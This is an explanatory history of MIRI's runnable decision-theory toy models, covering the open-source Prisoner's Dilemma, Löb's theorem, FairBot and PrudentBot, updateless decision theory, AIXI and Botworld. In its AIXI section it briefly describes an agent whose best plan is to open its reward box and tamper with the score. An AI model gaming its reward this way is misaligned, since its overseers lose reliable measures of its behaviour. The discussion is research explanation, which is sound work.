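# MIRI's runnable toy models for decision theory, and what became of them

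## Why MIRI wanted decision problems that a computer could run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep artificial intelligence safe once it becomes more capable than people. Between about 2013 and 2017, its researchers used unusually small and exact models to work on decision theory, the study of what it means to choose well. They defined agents by formulas of logic, built a grid world in which robots can take each other apart, and rebuilt that world inside a proof assistant, which is software that checks mathematical proofs. Some of these models ran on an ordinary computer. This family of tools can fairly be called an "executable toy-world program", though there is no sign that MIRI ever ran a single project under that name. In this report, a toy model is a deliberately simple formal setting in which one can state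 a problem exactly.

MIRI had only recently become a research group when this work began. Until January 2013 it was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which also ran a conference and taught rationality. It gave both activities away, and MIRI (2013) described what remained as "a singular focus on research". MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) called the change a shift from "movement-building" to technical work. A workshop on logic, probability and reflection had already taken place on 11–18 November 2012. MIRI (2013) listed four participants: Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. All four later co-authored the paper on cooperating programs that opens the technical part of this history.

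MIRI wanted to know how an agent should decide when it is itself a program. Other parties can read a program, copy it, predict it by running it, or rewrite it, and the program may be able to rewrite itself. Theories of rational choice were developed for human beings, who rarely face any of this. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) sought a precisely defined procedure that takes a description of a problem and returns the best available decision. They granted that nobody could ever run such a procedure, but thought that writing it down would show that someone understood the problem. They doubted that people who could not define the best decision in theory were ready to build heuristics for finding it in practice.

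*MIRI's Approach*, an essay from the institute's 2015 fundraiser, explains this preference for simplicity. The institute looked for problems that would remain unsolved even in a far easier version, for instance with unlimited computing power and a trivial goal. The essay's example is chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfect chess by searching every possible line of play. No computer can finish that search, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion some decades later, did not attempt it, but a programmer without Shannon's idea of a game tree would hardly have known where to start. *Unbounded analysis*, a companion piece on the method, similarly argues that if people cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, they are confused about what the problem is. The central claim of *MIRI's Approach*, which it concedes is controversial, is that problems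 found this way will matter for real systems whatever their architecture.

MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed decision theory alongside realistic world-models, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one has not settled) and Vingean reflection (how to reason about a successor too capable to predict step by step).

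### The Prisoner's Dilemma with open source code

The simplest problem of this kind is an old one with a new rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, your own listed first, the game looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
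| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns you one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Anatol Rapoport was among those who resisted that conclusion. He argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational will reason alike, and so should both cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) retells the argument and calls a later version of it controversial. Each player does have to put a lot of faith in how the other reasons. Players have firmer grounds for cooperating if each submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) points out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read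 and compare, an idea Tennenholtz traced to John von Neumann. The paper then considers a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the texts differ, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium of the larger game in which the moves are programs.

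R. P. McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had both found the trick before Tennenholtz's paper. Howard wrote a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when given a copy of itself. Ken Binmore had also imagined players as machines that exchange their code before a game, though he still thought cooperation was irrational.

The result shows only that cooperation is possible when programs can read each other's source code, not that they will cooperate. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because the best response to a certain defector is to defect. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what the others cannot prevent him from getting. The set-up also assumes that the code on display is the code that will run, which somebody has to guarantee.

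A more practical problem is that the program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, recount that Howard himself noticed that adding a few spaces makes the program a different player, even though it still does the same thing. If two people independently write the same sensible rule in different words, their programs will therefore defect against each other. A programmer can add a list of approved opponents, but Barasz and colleagues objected that somebody must then do all the relevant thinking beforehand, outside the program. They named the original program CliqueBot and compared a population of such agents to a war between incompatible cliques. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that four other programs designed for cooperation all cooperate with one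 another under suitable settings, but none of them cooperates with CliqueBot.

A program might compare behaviour instead of text, but no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. It might simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program finishes. Van der Hoek and colleagues looked instead for outcomes in which every program's condition for acting is true. But if two programs each cooperate if the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their conditions. Barasz and colleagues noted that in many cases there are several such outcomes or none, so the method does not determine what a program should do.

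### Löb's theorem

Another way to learn what a program will do is to prove it. Bárász and his co-authors used proofs this way with two agents, FairBot and PrudentBot. The approach depends on a theorem that looks wrong at first.

Take a formal system that can reason about whole numbers, such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for them. Computer programs and proofs can both be coded as numbers, so the system can also express claims about programs and about its own proofs. Write □p for the claim "p is provable", meaning that a proof of p exists in the system. Löb's theorem then reads:

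If the system proves □p → p, then the system proves p.

The formula □p → p means "if p is provable, then p". By the theorem, the system can prove this formula only when it can prove p itself, although one would expect it to prove the formula for every p, since we trust arithmetic to prove only true things.

One example is a sentence H that is true exactly when H is provable, which logicians can build with a standard technique for self-reference. H is provable and true, although its definition seems to allow it to be unprovable and false instead. The system can prove □H → H because that is half of the definition, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves H. Two programs that each wait for a proof of the other's cooperation are in a similar position.

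The same theorem limits how far a system can trust itself. Let p be "0 = 1". If the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1 and be worthless. So a sound system cannot even prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. An agent that acts only on proofs has a corresponding problem when it considers building a successor that reasons from the same axioms. Provability logic, or GL, collects the rules for □, including Löb's theorem.

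### Newcomb's problem and updateless decision theory

Being readable also matters outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only box B, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The contents are already fixed when you choose. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only box B average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000.

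Causal decision theory, which compares actions only by what they bring about, recommends taking both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is inside. Evidential decision theory, which compares actions by what you should expect to find given that you take them, recommends taking one. Philosophers still disagree, and many hold that two-boxers choose correctly and the predictor simply rewards irrationality. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a later paper from the MIRI circle, reports this reply and rejects it. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of that paper, defends taking both boxes even when they are transparent, because you are then sure to get $1,000 more than by taking one. The dispute is over whether to judge the choice with the boxes already filled or the kind of agent that makes it.

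MIRI's researchers had a particular reason to care about the kind of agent, since a programmer chooses it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can read a trading program's code and has written a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He releases the virus only if he is confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, a causal decision theorist pays because paying is cheaper, so the researcher releases it. If he could see that the program would refuse, he would not release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein also find fault with evidential reasoning, which in another of their stories leads an agent to pay $100 million only because paying would be good news about a scandal that the payment cannot affect.

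Updateless decision theory (UDT) was the main alternative under discussion. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and he framed it from the start as a question about code. Imagine that you are a program S, and that the world is a larger program that calls S somewhere inside it. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor then takes a few lines:

```
def world():
    box_b = 1000000 if S() == "one box" else 0
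    if S() == "one box":
        return box_b
    else:
        return box_b + 1000
```

The world program calls S twice, once to make the prediction and once to choose between the boxes. Both calls run the same program, so they return the same answer. If S returns "one box", the world program returns 1,000,000, and if S returns "both", it returns 1,000. UDT chooses the output that makes the world program return the highest payoff.

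The word "updateless" refers to a further step, which another of Dai's examples illustrates. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying looks like a loss. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average if the predictor is perfect, so UDT pays. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes this as acting on a commitment you would have liked to make earlier, even though you never made it. Dai's first version of UDT chose an output for the input it had received, and his revision, UDT1.1, chose a whole policy at once. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out both versions formally.

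This approach had a large gap, which Dai acknowledged. To compare outputs, S must work out what would follow if it returned each of them, though it will return only one. Supposing that a program returns an output it does not return is called a logical counterfactual. Dai left the reasoning about these counterfactuals to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that nobody knew how to write.

### AIXI and the Cartesian boundary

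The best-known formal model of a general learning agent was of little help here. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with the theory of sequential decisions and called the result AIXI. The agent treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its environment, discards those that disagree with what it has observed, and gives shorter programs more weight. In simplified form, it picks the plan π with the highest value of

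V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, π)

where the sum runs over the surviving programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward the plan would collect if q were the environment. Each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's weight.

No computer can carry out this calculation. Hutter therefore added AIXItl, a version limited to programs of length l that run for time t, and claimed that it is still more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits. Its running time grows as t · 2^l. For programs of 300 bits, 2^l is about 10^90, so AIXItl is computable but far too slow to run in practice.

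The formula assumes that the agent and the environment q affect each other only through fixed input and output channels. The agent sends actions to q and receives observations and rewards, and no q can interfere with the computation that evaluates the sum. This is the Cartesian boundary, named after Descartes's separation of mind and matter.

Physical machines do not respect the boundary between an agent and its environment. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation containing only the features its designers thought relevant would never have produced that result. *MIRI's Approach* makes a related point about reward. Brute-force search in Hutter's style works if the scores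 come from an indestructible box, but with an ordinary box the best-scoring plan is probably to open it and tamper with the score. An AIXI agent also cannot model the fact that others may be reading its code, which is central to the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma. MIRI used the term "embedded agent" for the realistic case, an agent that is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) later described such an agent as having to reason about itself as one more physical system, with parts that can change.

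### What a computer could add

People have called all the models in this history "toy models," but a computer can handle more of some than of others.

AIXI is a written model, a set of definitions and theorems that no machine will ever run. One can expect such a model to yield proofs and sometimes to reveal an assumption that nobody had examined. The danger is that a missing part can look as if it has been supplied. Dai's world programs, for example, would run on any laptop if someone supplied the subroutine S, but the S he described does not exist.

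In a computable model, a computer can work out the outcomes without running the agents. FairBot, as first defined, searches through all possible proofs. There are infinitely many, so, as Oesterheld points out, FairBot is not a program in the usual sense. But provability logic determines how it plays against other agents of its kind, and two of the 2014 paper's authors wrote ordinary software that checked the paper's results. Such a model lets researchers test their derivations and try many pairings quickly. Determining whether an agent with limited time would find the proofs requires a separate theorem.

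In a running world, the agents are programs that execute inside a simulated environment, where other agents may inspect or destroy them. MIRI's example was Botworld, a grid world from 2014. Whoever builds such a world must specify everything, including what happens to a robot's memory when another robot dismantles it. MIRI built Botworld to put a formal theory of agents into an awkward situation, such as having its code read, and find the smallest example in which the theory breaks. Botworld was not intended for tournaments between decision theories, and a failure with a traceable cause suited its purpose better than scores would. When a reader asked for a tournament in the discussion around *Exploring Botworld*, a commenter replied that if you can program what two theories would do in some situation, the situation is probably simple enough to analyse by hand, and that nobody could yet implement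 either theory in general.

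## Modal agents: programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, 2013–2014

Programs that decide whether to cooperate by comparing source code will defect if the wording differs at all, and programs that simulate each other may never finish. In a 2010 post on the discussion site LessWrong, Vladimir Slepnev described a program that avoids both problems. It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a general theory around this program, which they named FairBot. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the full account, and *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues,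 2014) gives a shorter one.

The six wanted a program that cooperates with suitable strangers and is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. With the payoffs used earlier, an unexploitable program never scores 0.

For most of the theory, LaVictoire and colleagues dropped Slepnev's limit on the length of proofs. They instead let their agents consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a statement has a proof. They call this mainly a conceptual simplification, because the theorems also have versions for agents that search only for proofs up to a large enough length.

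### Four agents and their formulas

The notation [X(Y)] means "X cooperates with Y". As before, □p means that p is provable in Peano Arithmetic (PA). The symbol ⊤ is a statement that is always true, and ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "exactly when".

A modal agent X has a formula φ that determines what X does against any opponent Z:

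[X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)])

The inputs are statements about what Z does against X and against a fixed list of other modal agents, Y₁ to Yₙ. Every such statement must appear inside a □, so X can act on what PA proves about Z but not directly on what Z does. Each agent on the list must have a lower rank than X, which keeps the definitions from being circular. Agents that refer to no others have rank 0, agents that refer only to those have rank 1, and so on.

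| Agent | When it cooperates with X | Formula | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | Never | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot | □[X(FairBot)] | 0 |
| PrudentBot | PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot | □[X(PrudentBot)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DefectBot)]) | 1 |

The definitions of FairBot and PrudentBot each refer to the program being defined. This is legitimate because programmers can write a program that reproduces its own source code, and logicians have an equivalent technique for formulas.

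PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so PA+1 is stronger. The formula □(¬□⊥ → q) means that PA proves that if PA is consistent, then q. This is equivalent to PA+1 proving q.

LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot easily proves that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates in return and earns 2 points where defecting would have earned 3. They argue that people who see this as decent behaviour are too quick to picture the opponent as a person. In their example, you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but you know that it almost certainly won't. Formally, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that plays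 CooperateBot, and nobody thinks you should cooperate by infecting your friends. When he announced the paper, LaVictoire likewise warned against making concessions to rocks for not having fallen on you. He added that if you care about an opponent's welfare and prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting them, the payoffs are different and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

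Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection when FairBot plays FairBot, although mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The argument doesn't depend on the two FairBots having the same text, so they can be written independently. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if PA proves B, and FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves A. So PA proves □B → A and □A → B, which follow directly from the two source codes.
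2. Together these give (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B. PA can prove this fact about its own proofs, so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. This has the form □p → p, with "A and B" in the place of p. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

The proof each FairBot searches for therefore exists, so both cooperate. Slepnev found this result first, in an unpublished 2012 draft, and the six authors reproduced his proof with his permission.

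The same argument does not establish mutual defection, because a proof of defection, unlike a proof of cooperation, would require PA to prove its own consistency. FairBot defects when a certain proof does not exist, so to prove that it defects, PA would have to prove that some statement has no proof in PA. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that even one statement is unprovable amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do.

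FairBot is also unexploitable if PA proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

### Settling a match without searching for proofs

A short calculation settles what these agents would do. It uses a chain of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. They are only a bookkeeping device, which logicians call a Kripke model. Each statement is true or false at each world, with a single special rule for provability:

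□p is true at a world when p is true at all earlier worlds.

World 0 has no earlier worlds, so every statement that begins with □ is true there, including □⊥. □⊥ is false from world 1 on, because ⊥ is false at world 0. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares the method to checking a formula of ordinary logic with a truth table instead of writing out a proof.

PA proves one of these statements about a match exactly when the statement is true at every world in the chain, and PA+1 proves it exactly when it is true at every world from 1 on. Once the truth values stop changing from one world to the next, they give the agents' actual moves.

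The table works out two matches. "Yes" means that the statement on the left is true at that world.

| Statement | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬□⊥ (PA is consistent) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **FairBot against PrudentBot** | | | | |
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | yes | no | no | no |
| If PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot | yes | yes | yes | yes |
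| FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | | | | |
| CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| If PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | yes | no | no | no |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | yes | yes | no | no |

When FairBot plays PrudentBot, PrudentBot tests how FairBot treats DefectBot. FairBot's formula against DefectBot is □⊥, which is true only at world 0. The statement "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore true at every world, since its "if" part is false at world 0. FairBot always passes the test, so each agent cooperates at a world if the other has cooperated at all earlier worlds. Both therefore cooperate at world 0, which has no earlier worlds, then at world 1, and so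 on.

CooperateBot fails that test because it never defects against DefectBot. The statement "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore true only at world 0, again because the "if" part is false there. At world 1, the test covers only world 0, so PrudentBot still cooperates. From world 2 on, the test also covers world 1, where the statement is false, so PrudentBot defects. PrudentBot therefore scores 3 points against CooperateBot.

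This procedure works because every statement about the opponent must appear inside a □. An agent's action at one world therefore depends only on earlier worlds, so one can fill in the table from left to right without guessing. Each match has exactly one solution, which the method of van der Hoek and colleagues could not guarantee.

The answers settle after finitely many worlds. A statement that begins with □ is true in a world if what follows the □ is true in every earlier world. Each new world has one more earlier world than the last, so such a statement can change from true to false but never back. The formulas for a match contain finitely many of these statements, and if none changes between one world and the next, none will ever change again. If there are k of them, the match has settled by world k at the latest.

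The chain also explains why PrudentBot needs PA+1. If it used plain PA for both searches, it would need a proof in PA that its copy defects against DefectBot before it could cooperate with that copy. No such proof exists, because at world 0 every □ is true and the copy cooperates even with DefectBot. Two copies would therefore cooperate at world 0 and defect from world 1 on. A search in PA+1 excludes world 0, so the copies still cooperate from world 1 on.

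### How robust the cooperation is

PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. No modal agent of rank 0 can do all of this. If a rank-0 agent X and FairBot cooperate with each other, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and therefore that FairBot cooperates with X. X's formula has only one input, the opponent's action against X, and PA proves that this input is "cooperate" for both FairBot and CooperateBot. X must therefore cooperate with CooperateBot too. PrudentBot can treat the two differently because it also examines how its opponent acts against a third agent, DefectBot.

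It has been proved that two modal agents' actions against each other depend only on their formulas, not on the wording of their programs, and that a modal agent responds in the same way to any two opponents that provably always act alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with itself but not with a reworded copy. A FairBot written in BASIC and one written in another language cooperate the first time they meet.

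Two FairBots can cooperate without having the same axioms. LaVictoire and colleagues note that a FairBot searching for proofs in PA+1 cooperates with one whose axioms include the claim that PA is inconsistent. The two systems only need to share a part strong enough for the argument from Löb's theorem. However, an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent would exploit the FairBot with the false axiom, because that FairBot would "prove" that the opponent will cooperate.

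PrudentBot is somewhat more selective. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 does not cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, where PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. The weaker PrudentBot would have to prove in PA+1 that the stronger one defects against DefectBot. That proof requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. PrudentBot can cooperate with more programs if it keeps PA for the proof that the opponent cooperates with it and uses a much stronger system for the proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. LaVictoire and colleagues say that this change does not make PrudentBot less safe.

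### Why no agent is best against everyone

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but when opponents can be any program, no agent does best against all of them. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, and X then does worse against that opponent than other programs do.

Such an opponent has to recognise X's text, which no modal agent can do, but the same problem arises when the field is restricted to modal agents. If two modal agents act differently against some third modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. One example is TrollBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 points against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets only 1. Nobody would write CooperateBot to win at the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the example suggests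 that "best against every opponent" is too strict a standard. Barasz and colleagues therefore considered a weaker one, under which an agent should make the right choice in each match and accept that others may punish it for its choices in other matches.

This standard also has problems. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. JustBot and FairBot act alike against everyone, so no modal agent can treat them differently, even though the right responses to them are different. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else gets 3 points against JustBot, because JustBot looks only at how its opponent treats FairBot.

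Modal agents can also miss chances for mutual cooperation. For each number K, an agent called WaitFairBot defects at every world up to K. From world K+1 on, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at world K and at every later world so far. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. The paper omits the proof for lack of space, but it is short when stated in terms of worlds. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot from some world on, and choose K at least as large as that world's number. When X reaches world K, WaitFairBot has so far done exactly what DefectBot does, so X defects. WaitFairBot then defects at world K+1 and every later world.

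A reader of LaVictoire's announcement found another family of awkward opponents. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level simulates how the agent it faces would play against the level below, then copies that move. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, which defects in return, and this repeats at every higher level. PrudentBot therefore earns 3 points at level 0 and 1 point at each level after that. FairBot cooperates and earns 2 points at every level, so it is ahead by level 2, with a total of 6 points to PrudentBot's 5.

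Someone replying in the same discussion classed these opponents with those that punish an agent for playing correctly against somebody else, and expected CooperateBots to be more common in reality. The full paper similarly calls PrudentBot "good enough" among the modal agents one might expect to meet. This judgement about which opponents are likely is plausible for TrollBot, which it seems only a logician would build. It is less convincing for the simulating opponents, since copying what somebody did in a test is a fairly natural rule.

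The 2014 paper left open whether every useful notion of optimality fails. It suggested looking at agents outside the modal class, such as one that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent is unexploitable and will cooperate with it. It also raised the question of games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition by giving each agent one formula for every available action and requiring that provability logic prove exactly one of them true. This makes the matches well defined, but it does not by itself give two agents a way to choose among several good outcomes. The 2014 paper had already pointed out that agents like FairBot turn other games into problems of coordination or bargaining.

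### The software and its users

Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that works out the result of a match between any two reasonably simple modal agents. LaVictoire had earlier designed an agent called Masquerade, which did almost everything he wanted but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. As LaVictoire recounted, the group found nothing better until it had the program to help, and then it found PrudentBot. He did not describe exactly how the program helped. Even so, this is a fairly clear case of software contributing to a discovery in decision theory, and it depended on a theory that made each match easy to compute.

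The group put the code in a public repository named *provability*. MIRI researchers later extended it from games to single-agent decision problems. *A primer on provability logic* mentions a proposal by Slepnev to restate updateless decision theory in this logic, and calls modal agents a "really useful" way to reason about programs that have access to each other's source code.

Jaime Sevilla, a student of mathematics and computer engineering in Madrid, wrote an independent version in 2016 as a Wolfram summer school project, which he described in *Modal logic in the Wolfram Language*. He later called it hugely inefficient, but thought it might help someone who wanted to compute a couple of matches or read an introduction. Wolfram's profile, *Jaime Sevilla*, also lists him as a MIRI summer fellow. The known users of these evaluators were thus mostly people in or near MIRI, who used them to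 help work on a small mathematical theory.

### A tournament in which programs really ran

While the paper was circulating as a preprint, Alex Mennen organised a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong. The deadline was 5 July 2013, and the prize was half a bitcoin. Each contestant submitted one function written in Scheme. The function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". Each program played every other program once.

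A program could run its opponent's code to see what the opponent would do, but had to allow for the time this took. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if the program had defected. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain by failing to finish or by making someone else fail. He barred programs from opening files, and any program that needed its own source code had to contain the means of reproducing it.

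None of this suited FairBot or PrudentBot. A commenter on Barasz and colleagues' announcement advised against entering an agent that searches through proofs, because it would always run out of time before finding the kind of proof that Löb's theorem guarantees. The commenter suggested that contestants could instead write agents that first check whether the opponent belongs to an agreed modal format and then do the calculation with worlds, or that the organiser could accept formulas instead of programs and work out the matches himself. Either way, the quick method would work only for opponents already written in the right form.

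Mennen received 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, though Sy's was more likely to defect than cooperate.

Much of this ranking was luck. Three entries played identically, always cooperating, but scored 24, 26 and 28. When one reader reran the contest 100 times and averaged the scores, Sy's program fell from first place to third, rpglover64's from second to seventh, and THE BLACK KNIGHT's from third to sixth.

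A contestant named Quinn wrote the program that did best in the averaged results. It cooperated with the three entries that always cooperated, and against all others it waited nine seconds and then defected. Quinn explained the delay as a trap for opponents that simulated the program more than once. These would run out of time and score 0 instead of the 1 point they would have got from mutual defection. Quinn scored 1 either way, so the trap helped only by lowering rivals' scores. Mennen's scoring rule had not removed the incentive to do this, because contestants were competing for first place, not just for points.

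A program by selbram placed second on average. It simulated its opponent and never cooperated in the original contest. Selbram had expected many more entries that copied their opponents' moves, and therefore more mutual cooperation.

PrudentBot did not take part, so these results are not evidence against it. They are also weak evidence about what works in general, because each pair played only one round and the entries were written hastily. They do show two things that the modal theory leaves out, delay and bugs. In the theory, every proof that exists gets found, so delay gives no advantage, but here it was part of the most successful strategy. The theory also assumes that agents are written correctly, but several contestants reported bugs, and one noticed before submitting that his program cooperated with a defector and defected against itself.

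### The objection about strangers

In the comments on LaVictoire's announcement, a reader asked how effective a real PrudentBot would be. Someone replied "Probably pretty low", explaining that most real-world cooperation rests on kinship, repeated dealings or reputation, and that people rarely meet a stranger whose source code they can reliably access.

LaVictoire and colleagues conceded in print that access to an opponent's source code would be unusual even among artificial agents. But they argued that agents that deal with each other normally know something about each other, and that ordinary game theory often neglects this knowledge. Complete access is the limiting case, and they called it a "reasonable starting point" for studying how much such knowledge matters.

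This is a good defence of the subject as mathematics, but it does not address the word "reliable" in the objection. Partial knowledge of an opponent is common, but the theorems also require the displayed code to be genuine. Readers also debated this under the announcement. One observed that software often comes with its code and runs on a machine the recipient controls, which seems a natural setting for such proofs. Others answered that users today rely mostly on reputation and on restricting what a program can do, and that someone could hide bad behaviour in the hardware or in the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program.

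The authors named the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most prominent artificial feature of their model, followed by the enormous computations that even the bounded agents might need. They answered "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They saw only the slightest analogy to the way people read each other's minds, and thought that the model would not apply straightforwardly even to governments and corporations, which might be closer to their agents. They claimed to have shown that a decision theory that handles such cases sensibly is possible, but did not claim that it is practical.

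## Botworld and the game that AIXI cannot win, 2014

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein built Botworld to study agents whose opponents can take them apart, or refuse to deal with them until they rewrite themselves. Modal agents such as FairBot can read each other's code, but their opponents can't do either of these things. Soares and Fallenstein wrote Botworld in the weeks before Soares joined MIRI full-time on 1 April 2014, and MIRI released it on 10 April. The technical report is a "literate" program, a single file that people can read as an explanation and a computer can run as Haskell code.

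Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change at once, in steps. Each cell's next state depends only on its own contents and those of its immediate neighbours. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, a cell is either on or off. A cell in Botworld is either a wall or a square that can hold any number of robots and items. Each robot contains a small computer.

### Bodies, memories and commands

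*Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014) gives the code without the explanations. The code fixes many details that a description in words could leave open. For instance, the grid wraps around, so a robot that walks off the right-hand side comes back on the left unless the designer has put a wall there. The code also specifies what happens to each part of a robot that another robot destroys.

| Part | What it does | After destruction |
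|---|---|---|
| Frame | Sets the robot's colour and its strength, which limits the weight it can carry | Lies on the ground as an item |
| Processor | Sets how many instructions the robot can run in each step | Lies on the ground as an item |
| Registers | Store the robot's program and data, each up to a fixed size | Lie on the ground as items, but empty |
| Inventory | Holds whatever the robot is carrying | Lies on the ground |

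Besides these parts, the only items are shields and cargo. The designer of a game decides how much cargo is worth. A frame weighs 100 units, while a shield, a processor or a register weighs 1, so only a strong robot can carry off another robot's frame.

A robot can give one of seven commands in each step.

| Command | Effect | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Move | The robot goes to one of the eight neighbouring squares | A wall |
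| Lift | It picks up an item from its square | The item is too heavy, or another robot tries to use it in the same step |
| Drop | It puts down an item it is carrying | It has no such item |
| Inspect | It receives a copy of another robot's entire memory | The other robot leaves, or has enough shields |
| Destroy | It breaks another robot into parts | The other robot leaves, or has enough shields |
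| Build | It makes a new robot from one frame, one processor and any number of registers, and chooses what the new memory contains | Another robot tries to use one of the parts in the same step |
| Pass | Nothing | |

Shields protect against inspection as well as destruction. Each attempt uses up one shield, but if the attempts in a single step outnumber the target's shields, all the attempts succeed. Two robots acting together can therefore destroy a target that would have survived either one alone.

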